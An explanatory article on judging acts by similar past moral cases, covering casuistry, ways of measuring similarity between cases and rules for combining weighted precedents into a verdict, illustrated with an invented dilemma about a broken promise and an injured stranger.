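# Moral judgement from similar past cases: weighted precedents, genuine dilemmas and graded verdicts

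## What it means to judge an act by past cases

Case-based moral judgement means deciding whether an act is right or wrong by comparing it with similar acts that people have already judged. The person judging finds the past cases most like the new one and applies their verdicts to it, giving more weight to closer matches. Common-law courts do roughly this when they follow earlier decisions, as do hospital ethicists when they treat a new patient's case as another instance of a well-known one and then ask what difference the new details make. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also built programs that work this way, using a method called case-based reasoning. Such a program finds the most similar past problem in its memory, adapts the old solution, tests it and stores the result for future use.

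Suppose Nora has promised to sit with a dying friend tonight. On an empty road she finds a stranger with a broken leg. May she drive him to hospital if that means breaking her promise?

Nora's predicament is a *case*: a described situation with an act whose moral standing is in question, here the drive to the hospital at the promise's expense. A *precedent* is a case that already has a verdict and that someone uses to judge a new one. The *case base* is the whole stock of precedents available to the judge or program. A *verdict* is the moral label that an act receives, and there are four of them:

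- Forbidden: doing the act is wrong.
- Permissible: doing the act is not wrong, and neither is leaving it undone.
- Supererogatory: the act is good beyond what duty requires, so leaving it undone is not wrong.
- Obligatory: leaving the act undone is wrong.

If the drive is forbidden, Nora must go on to her friend. If it is obligatory, she must break her promise. Under either of the other two verdicts she may choose, though if the drive is supererogatory it is also to her credit. (Philosophers often use "permissible" more widely, for everything that is not forbidden. The narrower sense suits a label better, because each act then gets exactly one.)

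### Treating like cases alike

The usual reason given for letting someone's earlier verdict bear on what Nora does tonight is the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. The maxim goes back to Aristotle, who put it in terms of shares. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a just division involves at least four terms, two people and two portions, and that the division is just when the portions stand in the same ratio as the people. Quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. A partner who did half the work has a complaint if he receives a third of the profit, and so does a partner who did two thirds of the work and receives half.

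Aristotle saw the difficulty with this. Everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, but supporters of democracy identify merit with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. The same difficulty arises when the maxim is applied to cases. Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so a judge can't apply the maxim without a view about which likenesses matter.

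The principle that the same case deserves the same verdict is also too weak to support a vote among precedents. Taken strictly, it covers only cases that match in every relevant respect, and Nora is unlikely to find one. To conclude that a fairly similar case probably deserves the same verdict, she must also assume that small differences seldom change a verdict. This seems right for much of everyday life, but sometimes it is plainly false. For example, a surgeon's cut can be right with the patient's consent and wrong without it, even if nothing else differs.

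For that reason the like-cases maxim has a counterpart, that significantly different cases should be treated differently. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1982) pairs the two in *Equity and Principles*. In his account of Roman law, the like-cases maxim governed disputes that a general rule could settle, and its counterpart governed those that called for discretion. Anyone who judges from precedents needs both, since a precedent's likeness to the new case is a reason to follow it and any relevant difference is a reason not to.

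### Down from a principle, or across from a case

In the more familiar picture of moral reasoning, we apply general principles to particular acts. John Arras (1994), in *Principles and Particularity*, a study of how medical ethics came to rely on cases, gives a simple example: it is wrong to lie to patients; Dr Jones has lied to a patient; therefore Dr Jones has done something wrong. The argument is valid, but it looks decisive only because it leaves out another principle, that doctors should act for the patient's good. Dr Jones lied to lift the patient's spirits and perhaps speed his recovery. Medical ethicists now mostly agree that respect for the patient outweighs the comfort of a lie, but, as Arras points out, they reached that ranking after a long struggle, and in some countries the argument continues.

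Nora can build two such syllogisms. In the first, it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, and the drive would break one. In the second, it is wrong to leave an injured man on an empty road, and going to the friend would leave him there. Both arguments are valid, but she cannot act on both conclusions, and she lacks a ranking of the two principles. Some moral theories supply one, but Arras doubts that any theorist has shown why a favoured value should win in every situation. The best-known framework in medical ethics, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, lists four principles (autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice) in no fixed order and leaves the weighing to judgement.

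Reasoning from case to case starts with a particular case instead of a general principle. Arras takes the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments as the clear case of wrongful research and compares them with a study proposed by a nursing home director, who wants to learn why elderly patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. The patients cannot give informed consent. If the lesson of the Nazi experiments is that research always needs the subject's consent, the study cannot go ahead. The alternative is to compare the two cases in detail. The Nazi doctors performed lethal procedures on enslaved prisoners in death camps. The nursing home researchers would film patients at meals, in a regulated home with a review board, after the families had agreed. Arras suggests that these differences might be large enough to justify the study without the patients' own consent.

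The example shows that a precedent matters less the more a new case differs from it, which is why closer precedents are given more weight. But a new act isn't acceptable just because it differs from a forbidden one. To approve of it, the judge needs a similar case that was judged acceptable, or some view of what made the original act wrong.

Judging by past cases is attractive because people are often surer of particular verdicts than of any principle behind them. Nearly everyone is more confident that the hypothermia experiments were wrong than of any theory about why, and Arras observes that most people would drop a theory under which the experiments were acceptable.

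Toulmin saw something similar in the mid-1970s, when he worked with a national commission that the United States Congress had set up to make recommendations on research with human subjects, including children and prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, and onlookers expected deadlock. By Toulmin's account, the commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, so long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer and easier ones. They disagreed afterwards, when each explained which principles justified the result, with the Catholics citing Catholic principles and the humanists citing humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that the principles added no support to the recommendations and, if anything, made them look shakier than they were.

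This is one participant's recollection, and he was arguing against what he saw as a cult of principles. Eleven people can also agree and still be wrong. The commissioners' principles may have influenced their verdicts all along, if Catholic and humanist ethics happen to coincide on most questions about experimenting on children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, it is an open question whether this kind of agreement is a good enough reason to stop applying theories to cases. But the story does support the narrower claim that people who share no theory can still share a stock of verdicts and reason from it together.

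How much else they must share is less clear. Toulmin, drawing on the legal historian Peter Stein, says that priests judged disputes in early Rome for about three hundred years without citing rules or even giving reasons. Rome was then small, and its citizens shared a tradition and trusted the priests. Rules were introduced when there were too many cases for the priests to handle. Junior judges, who did not have the same trust, had to give consistent rulings, and law schools needed something they could teach. A case base used by strangers cannot rely on that trust either, so its verdicts need some backing other than the standing of whoever gave them.

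### Casuistry and its paradigm cases

Moral reasoning from cases is traditionally called casuistry. It relies on *paradigm cases*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) explains as cases that people take as settled. The term is also used in health technology assessment (HTA), which advises public bodies on which treatments to fund. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* (2016) defines a paradigmatic case as one with a generally accepted solution, and gives past coverage decisions as an example of solved cases to which assessors refer. A paradigm case is therefore the most secure kind of precedent, since an ordinary precedent needs only a verdict, which people may dispute.

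A casuist begins by describing the new case in full. Medieval Catholic casuists had a checklist for this, adapted from Aristotle's categories: who did the act, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. The casuist then identifies the maxims that apply, such as "keep your promises", and finally compares the case with the paradigms to see which it most resembles. In the modern example of surrogate motherhood, a contract to bear a child for someone else is clearly acceptable if it is like an agreement with a babysitter, but not clearly acceptable if it is more like an agreement with a prostitute. The argument depends on whether the childcare or the payment for intimate use of the body is the more relevant feature.

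Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), trace casuistry from antiquity to a peak in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, when Jesuit priests relied on it in hearing confessions. It fell into disrepute from the middle of the seventeenth century, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal accused the Jesuits of using it to excuse the rich and well-born. Jonsen and Toulmin's book did much to revive it. Both men had worked on the commission on research subjects, and James Gaffney, in a review of the book, traces their interest in casuistry to that experience. He thought the best historical chapters showed how casuists modified accepted views about usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult.

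The modern revival includes radicals and moderates. Radicals hold that principles only summarize verdicts already reached on cases and have no authority of their own. Moderates let principles guide judgement but use cases to decide how much weight each principle gets. Arras argues that the radical position cannot work, because a judge who groups a new case with some precedents and not others must already have some standard of relevance, whether or not anyone has written it down.

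A pair of cases from the philosopher James Rachels illustrates the same problem. In one, a greedy cousin finds a boy unconscious in the bath and turns on the tap to drown him. In the other, the water is already running, and the cousin sits back and lets the boy drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between them, and inferred that the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral importance in general. But a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. Shelly Kagan called overlooking this the "additive fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that anyone who reasons from cases relies, at least implicitly, on some organising beliefs about how features combine.

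This objection seems correct, and it applies to numerical methods as much as to the Jesuits. Judging by precedent still relies on general moral beliefs, but they are harder to see because they are in the measure of likeness rather than the premises.

Casuists have had much less to offer when good analogies compete. According to the same encyclopedia entry, "there is little that can usefully be said" about how to reason in that situation, although lawyers have more to go on. In *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken*, Carson Strong lists as one of the main objections to the method that different choices of paradigm lead to different conclusions about the same case. Jonsen's version compares the new case with a single paradigm and a line-up of related cases, which makes the choice of paradigm critical. Strong's own version uses several paradigms, so someone has to decide how much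 each one counts, and it is tempting to use numbers for this.

### Nora's five precedents

Suppose Nora's case base holds five precedents. In each, somebody gave help instead of keeping an earlier commitment, and the verdict applies to giving that help. *Similarity* is a number from 0 to 1 for how alike two cases are in morally relevant respects. Both the cases and the scores are invented.

| Precedent | What happened | Verdict on helping | Similarity to Nora's case |
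|---|---|---|---|
| A | A lunch date broken to take a bleeding cyclist to hospital | Obligatory | 0.80 |
| B | A dying parent left, against a promise, for a neighbour's sprained ankle | Forbidden | 0.78 |
| C | A concert missed to push a stranded car | Permissible | 0.40 |
| D | A holiday given up to nurse a sick stranger | Supererogatory | 0.30 |
| E | A hospice shift abandoned to carry luggage | Forbidden | 0.25 |

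Nora's case is close to both A and B, but for different reasons. It shares the injured stranger and the trip to hospital with A, where only a lunch is at stake on the other side. It shares the deathbed and the promise with B, where only a sprained ankle weighs against them.

It is unclear which verdict Nora's case should get. The closest precedent, A, makes the drive obligatory, but its lead over B is just 0.02, and two precedents support "forbidden" while only one supports "obligatory". A and B conflict, yet neither verdict looks mistaken. Nora may have two real duties tonight and fail in one of them whatever she does, or there may just be too few cases, or scores too crude, to show which duty gives way. It is also unclear whether these verdicts can be combined. If all four lie on a single scale, C and D fall somewhere between A and B, and a judge might look for a compromise in the middle.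 Otherwise, such a compromise may not exist.

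## How similarity between moral cases is measured

A real judge or program would have to work out similarity scores like those for Nora's five precedents. There are four main ways to do this: add up the features that two cases share, compare the wording of their descriptions, match the relations between the people and events in them, or place the cases on a map and measure the distances between them. These methods can rank the same precedents differently, so the choice of method can change the verdict.

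### Adding up shared features

Weighted overlap is the simplest measure. We list the features that matter in the new case and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A precedent's similarity to the new case is the total weight of the listed features it shares. The weights below give Nora's precedents the same scores as before, if we assume a few extra details, such as that the luggage in E belonged to a friend.

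| Feature of Nora's case | Weight | A (cyclist) | B (ankle) | C (car) | D (nursing) | E (luggage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone needs help at once | 0.28 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The person in need is hurt or ill | 0.18 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| A dying person is waiting | 0.13 | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| The person in need is a stranger | 0.12 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
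| Somebody is counting on the helper | 0.12 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| The injury needs a hospital | 0.10 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The helper gave an explicit promise | 0.07 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| **Similarity** | **1.00** | **0.80** | **0.78** | **0.40** | **0.30** | **0.25** |

A lacks only the dying person and the explicit promise, which together weigh 0.20, so it scores 0.80. B lacks the stranger and the hospital, which together weigh 0.22.

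This version ignores anything in a precedent that has no counterpart in Nora's case. In B, for example, the person left behind is the helper's own parent, which a judge might want to count as a difference. More elaborate measures lower the similarity score for features that only one of the two cases has. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, mention statistical models built on overlapping and distinctive features as an alternative to the geometric method they use.

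### Comparing the wording

Listing features takes a lot of work, which text embeddings avoid. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with related content get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. We compute it by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles, and negative for arrows more than a right angle apart. A program that needs a number from 0 to 1 therefore has to rescale the scores or replace negative ones with 0.

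An ordinary embedding measures similarity without anyone having to choose moral weights, but it mostly reflects topic and phrasing, so it can treat two cases as similar even when people judge them differently. In *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) asked students at the University of Göttingen about a restaurant where a bomb is about to kill nine guests. In one version, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, somebody could save the nine by throwing one guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest. The two descriptions share nearly all their words, and the death counts are identical. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes), students leaned towards throwing the bomb and against throwing the guest. The same reversal appeared in three other pairs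 of cases, about a train, a virus and a torpedo.

This doesn't prove that the two acts differ morally. Each student saw only one version of each case, because pilot participants who saw both noticed the similarity and applied their verdict on one to the other. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall results, would say the pilot participants were right to do so. But anyone who accepts both majority verdicts needs a measure that puts the two cases far apart, and a measure based on wording will tend to put them close together.

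Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, retrained embeddings for moral purposes using contrastive learning, which moves texts of the same kind closer together and texts of different kinds further apart. They wanted the embedding space to separate several elements of morality rather than place texts on one scale from right to wrong. The moral content of such a space comes from whoever decided which training texts were of the same kind.

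### Matching relations

Structure mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, compares relations instead of words. It needs each case as a set of statements about who does what to whom and what causes what. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, describe how the standard program for it, the Structure Mapping Engine, works:

1. It pairs the people, things and events of the old case with those of the new one, looking for relations that the two cases share.
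2. If the old case contains a statement with no counterpart in the new one, such as a verdict, the program carries it over as a candidate inference.
3. It scores the match and divides by the score that the new case gets when matched with itself, so that a perfect match scores 1.

The bomb cases differ in their causal relations. Throwing the bomb onto the patio saves the nine by moving the bomb away from them, and the death outside is a side effect. Throwing a guest onto the bomb uses that guest's body to save the nine. In this respect the second act is more like one version of Waldmann and Dieterich's virus case, where doctors could save four patients with the bone marrow of a fifth but would leave the fifth paraplegic. In both, someone uses one person's body to rescue the others, although the virus case involves no bomb or restaurant.

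The program can only match relations that somebody has put into the description. When Blass and Forbus tested a program on Waldmann and Dieterich's cases, they first had it apply rules that added morally relevant facts, including whether an act used harm as a means. They did this because they followed the doctrine of double effect, under which harm can be permissible as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as a means of preventing it.

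Waldmann and Dieterich concluded from their own second experiment that people care about a different relation, namely whether the act redirects the threat or the victim. They gave 123 students one of three versions of a case in which a train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers. When the train could be diverted onto a side track, where it would hit two people, the average rating for acting was 4.85. The rating was 4.74 when the side track looped back, so that the two were used as a means because only the collision with them would stop the train from reaching the ten. It fell to 3.73 when the act pushed the two into the train's path. Another research group had found more reluctance in a looped-track case, which Waldmann and Dieterich attributed to its wording. Even a measure of structure therefore depends on an unsettled moral question, since a programmer who encodes "uses someone as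 a means" will group the looped track with the case where the two are pushed, while one who encodes "moves the victim" will group it with the ordinary side track.

According to the research that Blass and Forbus review, people largely recall past cases that resemble the new one on the surface. Structural likeness then determines which of these cases they reason from. People who judge from memory may therefore never recall the best precedent if its subject differs from that of the new case.

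### Peterson's map of moral cases

A geometric measure treats each case as a point, and similarity falls as the distance between points grows. If two cases have scores x and y on several dimensions, the usual distance between them is √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …), where the w's are weights. The formula 1/(1 + d), for example, converts a distance d into a similarity between 0 and 1.

The philosopher Martin Peterson asks people how similar whole cases are "from a moral point of view". He then uses multidimensional scaling to arrange the cases as points in two or three dimensions, so that the distances between them fit the reported similarities as well as possible. In the Swedish article *Moralens geometri* ("The geometry of morals"), Peterson (2017) compares this technique to drawing a flat map from distances measured along the surface of the earth, where some distortion is unavoidable.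 An alternative is to choose the dimensions beforehand, such as the severity of the injury and the seriousness of the promise.

Peterson developed the method at length in a book, *The Ethics of Technology* (2017). Lokhorst (2018), in a review of the book, quotes its four steps, which are roughly these:

1. Find paradigm cases, where there is little or no doubt about what ought to be done and why.
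2. For each one, identify the principle that best accounts for the verdict.
3. Compare all the cases, including those that aren't paradigms, for how similar they are to each other.
4. Divide the space into regions, so that each region contains the points that are closer to its own paradigm case than to any other.

The last step produces a Voronoi tessellation, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring paradigm cases. A new case falls under the principle of the region where it lands, and that principle supplies the verdict. If A were a paradigm for rescuing the injured and B a paradigm for keeping promises to the dying, Nora's case would lie just on A's side of the boundary.

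Peterson allows two ways of locating a paradigm case. Shea (2019) explains in another review of *The Ethics of Technology* that one can pick a case that seems typical before the comparison begins, or average the positions of several cases to which the principle clearly applies.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Shrader-Frechette, reviewing *The Ethics of Technology*, objected that it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person may be thinking of fairness and another of catastrophic consequences, so averaging their numbers combines answers to different questions. Lokhorst agreed, and listed more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, as examples of possible respects. He also asked why the map should have five principles, since four or six would divide the space just as neatly.

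Verheyen and Peterson ran their 2020 study in response. They surveyed 475 students in a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University and kept 392 after excluding those who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or admitted to making too little effort. The students read ten cases of 100 to 200 words, two for each of five principles: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. The two precaution cases concerned the launch of the space shuttle Challenger despite an engineer's warning and a solvent that might cause cancer. Each student rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale and chose a principle for each case. One group chose principles first and the other rated similarity first.

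The averaged ratings were very stable, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1 in both groups. Individual students agreed much less. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, and only 9% of students assigned all ten cases to the intended principles.

These figures are compatible because a large group can produce a stable average even when its members' ratings correlate only weakly. If the average correlation between n people is r, the standard formula for the reliability of their combined rating is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.29 and the 173 students of the first group, reliability is 0.99. With about 20 students, it was still 0.86 to 0.88, but 30% to 50% of the maps failed at least one statistical test for real structure.

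The study answers the strongest version of the objection, that the students were answering unrelated questions. If they had been, the two groups would hardly have produced such similar maps. Verheyen and Peterson also fitted a model that stretched or shrank the dimensions of a shared map to fit each student's ratings, and they found no student whose ratings were unrelated to it. So people seem to use some of the same considerations but weigh them differently.

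A weaker version of the objection still holds. At a correlation of 0.29, one student's ratings account for less than a tenth of the variation in another's, so a program that used the average ratings would match few individuals closely.

The wording of the cases may also partly explain the common structure. Shrader-Frechette had complained that Peterson's earlier descriptions were too thin and tended to mention only the considerations behind one principle. The same complaint could be made about the 2020 cases. One of them asks whether it was right to restrict the "independence, self-governance and freedom" of property owners who wanted to ban fracking, and the study's definition of the autonomy principle uses almost the same words. The students who rated similarity first had not yet seen the definitions, so they can't have been matching cases to them, but they may still have picked up cues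 in the text. A fuller description, of the kind that real decisions involve, would probably bring in several principles at once and make agreement harder.

### Why one paradigm case was not enough

The map depended on having two cases for each principle. Verheyen and Peterson tried all 32 ways of keeping only one, and the large majority of the resulting maps failed a test of whether the ratings were interchangeable. The students mostly agreed about which two cases belonged together, but agreed much less about the distances between principles, such as how far sustainability is from fairness. Small distances on the map also matched the ratings better than large ones did, so a vote that includes distant precedents may be less reliable.

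Using several paradigm cases, or prototypes, also has an advantage. With a single prototype for each principle, every boundary is sharp. With several, the boundary depends on which prototypes one picks. Suppose that cases lie along a line, with prototypes for rescue at 0 and 2 and prototypes for promise-keeping at 8 and 10. If we pick one from each side, the halfway point is 4, 5, 5 or 6, depending on the choice. A case at 3 falls under rescue every time. A case at 4.5 falls under rescue for three of the four choices, and under promise-keeping for the other. Verheyen and Peterson treat this proportion as a rough measure of how far a principle applies, so that everything between 4 and 6 is a borderline region. (Peterson goes further and holds that acts in such regions are right to a degree and wrong to a degree.)

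This happened with real data in Peterson's Swedish article, where one case came under either the cost-benefit principle or the precautionary principle, depending on which of two paradigm cases he used for the precautionary principle.

### The charge of circularity

Setting the weights for Nora's case requires deciding how much a promise matters compared with an injury, which is a large part of what she wanted to find out. Moving 0.03 of the weight from the hospital to the promise lowers A's score to 0.77 and raises B's to 0.81. A judge who copies the verdict of the closest precedent would now forbid the drive instead of requiring it.

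Asking people for overall ratings hides this problem but doesn't remove it. Peterson accepts that claims about moral similarity are value judgements, and Verheyen and Peterson say that the ratings describe the situation after people have balanced the competing considerations. Shea found that when Peterson turned to actual cases, the weighing of moral factors returned in other forms, such as disagreement about which paradigm case was most similar.

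The best reply is that weights can be learned from verdicts. A program can look for weights that place cases with the same verdict close together, and someone can then test those weights on judged cases the program has not used. People only have to supply verdicts on particular cases and never have to state how much a promise matters in general. Those verdicts are still moral input, but judging by precedent relies on them anyway.

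How well this works depends on the case base. Nora's five precedents fit both weightings equally well, but the two weightings give opposite answers for her case. Many more precedents would narrow the range of possible weightings, especially pairs that differ in a single feature. The circularity objection is right that a similarity score is never morally neutral, but it doesn't show that such scores are useless.

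### Features that change sides

Learned weights can still go wrong if a feature has no fixed weight to learn. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, people's enjoyment of an act usually counts in its favour, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public flogging makes the flogging worse. A weighted overlap would treat enjoyment as a similarity between the flogging and a concert.

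Extreme holism, as Dancy describes it, holds that "no feature is a reason except in context". In the moderate form, which Dancy accepts, a feature can count for or against an act by default, but other features may reverse or cancel its effect. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) and a longer companion paper, the philosopher Guarini tested these ideas on an artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Dancy had suggested that such networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles.

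Guarini trained a network on 59 short cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with various motives and consequences, and tested it on 267 more. During training, the network received a verdict for each case, permissible or impermissible, but no information about which cases were alike. Each case still produced its own pattern of activity across 24 internal units, and these patterns can serve as coordinates in a 24-dimensional space. The network thus acquired a similarity measure as a by-product of learning verdicts.

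In this space, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents tended to move a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. Guarini concluded that each feature is best understood as having a constant direction and a weight that other features can increase or reduce. This is a middle position between fixed weights and holism. Guarini supports it with three versions of a story about people trapped in a cave by a large man stuck in the entrance. Depending on the version, they can free themselves by killing him, gravely wounding him, or asking him to exert himself a little. Killing him seems more like wounding him than like asking him to move, even if all three are permissible. This similarity is easy to explain if killing still counts against an act when other reasons outweigh it.

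Guarini's argument is stronger against extreme holism than against moderate holism. If nothing about a feature carried over from one case to the next, a learner could only store old cases and would have no basis for judging new ones. The evidence against moderate holism comes from a small network whose cases contain six motives and eight consequences, and these cases may not include a feature that counts for an act in one case and against it in another. A designer who accepts moderate holism can still use a similarity measure by letting weights depend on context, for instance by treating "enjoyment of someone's suffering" as a separate feature. This adds weights to learn and so requires more precedents.

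A case's distance from other cases does not always predict the network's verdict on it. In one case, which Guarini modelled on abortion after rape, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden that would have kept her bedridden for nine months. The network classified the killing as impermissible, in line with its training, yet the case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini's explanation is that one set of connections positions a case and another turns that position into a verdict, and that killing carries more weight in the second. Something similar might happen in people who condemn such an abortion, then are struck by its likeness to a case where they would allow a death, and change their minds.

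Judging by distance alone would have given a different verdict from the one the network had learned. The result also depends on which measure of distance is used. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group of cases is spread as well as where its centre lies, but accepts that a different measure might be better.

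## How similar precedents are combined into a verdict

Nora has a similarity score for each of her five precedents but still needs a rule to combine the scores and four different verdicts into one answer. Three rules are common. In the formulas, s₁ is the first precedent's similarity to the new case, s₂ is the second's, and so on.

- Single-nearest rule: find the precedent with the largest sᵢ and copy its verdict.
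- k-nearest majority: take the k precedents with the largest sᵢ and choose the commonest verdict among them. (The single-nearest rule is the version with k = 1, and the name "nearest-neighbour rule" covers both.)
- Weighted vote: for each verdict v, compute S(v) = Σsᵢ, the sum of the similarities of the precedents with that verdict, and choose the verdict with the largest sum.

A is the closest precedent, so the single-nearest rule makes the drive obligatory. Taking a majority of the nearest few doesn't help Nora much, because with k = 2, 3 or 4 every precedent has a different verdict. The first verdict to appear twice is "forbidden", with k = 5.

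The weighted vote of all five also forbids the drive. B and E together give "forbidden" 0.78 + 0.25 = 1.03, while "obligatory" gets 0.80, "permissible" 0.40 and "supererogatory" 0.30. The *margin* is the difference between the two largest sums divided by their total, here 0.23/1.83, or about 0.13. A tie has a margin of 0.

Small changes to the weighted vote can reverse the answer, although the precedents and their similarity scores stay the same:

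| Rule | Obligatory | Forbidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single nearest precedent | 0.80 | 0.78 | Obligatory |
| Majority of all five | 1 | 2 | Forbidden |
| Sum of similarities | 0.80 | 1.03 | Forbidden |
| Sum of squared similarities | 0.640 | 0.671 | Forbidden |
| Sum of cubed similarities | 0.512 | 0.490 | Obligatory |
| Average similarity | 0.80 | 0.515 | Obligatory |

### Numbers against closeness

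Squaring or cubing the similarities increases the number of distant precedents it takes to match a close one. In the plain sum, two precedents at 0.40 weigh as much as one at 0.80, but it takes four after squaring and eight after cubing. More generally, a judge can raise every similarity to some power p before adding. At p = 0 every precedent counts equally, and as p grows the closest one eventually outweighs all the rest combined. Nora's answer changes between p = 2.4 and p = 2.5.

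Precedent E, the hospice shift abandoned to carry luggage, makes the difference, since B alone can't outweigh A at any power. In the plain sum, E adds 0.25 to B's side, which is more than the 0.02 gap between A and B. After cubing, E adds only 0.016, and the gap has grown to 0.037. So the verdict on taking an injured man to hospital depends on how much weight a case about luggage gets. A judge who regards remote precedents as weak evidence will let them count a little, while one who thinks they concern a different question will want a high power or a small k.

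Averaging instead measures how close Nora's case is to the typical precedent behind each verdict. Oddly, this means that adding a precedent for a verdict can weaken it. Suppose A scored 0.70 instead of 0.80. With only A and B in the case base, the drive would be forbidden, by 0.78 to 0.70. Adding E, which also forbids, would lower the average for "forbidden" to 0.515 and make the drive obligatory.

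Averaging makes sense if the case base has more precedents for one verdict only because somebody happened to collect more of them. Dividing each verdict's sum by its number of precedents removes the advantage of having more. The judge then assumes, in effect, that the four verdicts are equally common among the situations to be judged. Nora has no particular reason to assume this, but with only five precedents she has little reason to trust their proportions either.

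### Case-based decision theory

Economists have studied this kind of vote as a general theory of choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people who face an unfamiliar decision rank their options by how well each has worked in similar situations. A remembered case consists of a problem q, an act a and a result r. To evaluate the same act in a new problem p, the decision maker multiplies the utility of each past result (a number for how good or bad it was) by the similarity of the two problems, and adds up the products:

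U(a) = Σ s(p, q)u(r), over all remembered cases in which somebody chose a.

*A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a book by two economists, gives the example of President Clinton deciding whether to send troops to Bosnia. The Gulf War counts in favour because it was a success, and Vietnam counts against, each in proportion to its similarity to Bosnia.

The sum has the same form as Nora's vote, but it adds up results instead of verdicts. Results can be good or bad to any degree, whereas verdicts have no degrees unless someone first places them on a numerical scale. With results, a past case can therefore count against an act, and one disaster can outweigh several mild successes.

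Which act scores higher also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Suppose one act has yielded a utility of 1 on each of ten occasions and another has yielded 4 on each of two, and all the past problems are equally similar to the new one. The first act scores 10 and the second scores 8. But if the decision maker regards anything below 2 as a disappointment and subtracts 2 from every utility, the first act scores −10 and the second scores 4. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this threshold the aspiration level. When it is low, an act can score highest simply because people have done it often.

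They also considered dividing each act's sum by the total similarity of the cases behind it, which gives an average utility. In their book, they accept that the average is more plausible when very similar problems keep recurring, but they treat the sum as the main rule. One difficulty with the average is that if an act has only one precedent, that precedent alone determines the act's value, even if its similarity to the new problem is 0.001.

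### The combination axiom

Why should anyone add similarities in the first place? In 2003, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Inductive Inference*, answered this for predictions. They imagined someone who ranks possible answers by plausibility on the basis of past cases, and who could produce such a ranking for any stock of cases. They then showed that a few consistency requirements force the rankings to come from a sum. Their book states the requirements for acts, and for moral verdicts they would be roughly these:

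1. Order: for any case base, the judge can rank all the verdicts, and the ranking contains no cycles.
2. Combination: if two separate case bases each favour one verdict over another, so does their union.
3. Archimedean axiom: if one case base favours a verdict over another, enough copies of it will outweigh any other case base.
4. Diversity: for any four verdicts, in any order, some possible case base would rank them in that order.

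A judge who meets all four requirements ranks verdicts as if each precedent gave every verdict a fixed number of points and the totals set the ranking. In the weighted vote, which is a special case, a precedent gives its own verdict points equal to its similarity to the new case and gives the other verdicts none. The theorem supports adding points but doesn't determine how steeply to discount distant precedents, so Nora could add plain, squared or cubed similarities and still meet the requirements.

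Diversity is assumed mainly because the proof needs it. The book admits that it fails when someone is choosing whether to sell 100, 200 or 300 shares and the middle option always ranks between the other two. The same problem would arise if the four verdicts lay on a single scale. But Nora's weighted vote ranks "forbidden" first and "obligatory" second, ahead of the two milder verdicts, which would be strange if they lay on such a scale.

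The combination axiom excludes some popular rules, including a majority vote among the k nearest precedents. Suppose k = 3, and each of two case bases holds one precedent for "obligatory" at similarity 0.9 and two for "forbidden" at 0.7. Each case base yields "forbidden" by two votes to one. When they are merged, the three nearest precedents are the two at 0.9 and one of those at 0.7, so the majority switches to "obligatory". Averaging also violates the axiom. In the earlier example with A at 0.70, it made the drive forbidden given A and B together, and also given E alone, but obligatory given all three.

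The axiom looks right in many moral examples. Suppose two hospitals keep separate records of cases where a doctor discovered a colleague's mistake, and each hospital's records on their own support the verdict that the doctor must tell the patient. It would be strange if the merged records supported silence, since merging them adds no new facts and changes none of the old verdicts.

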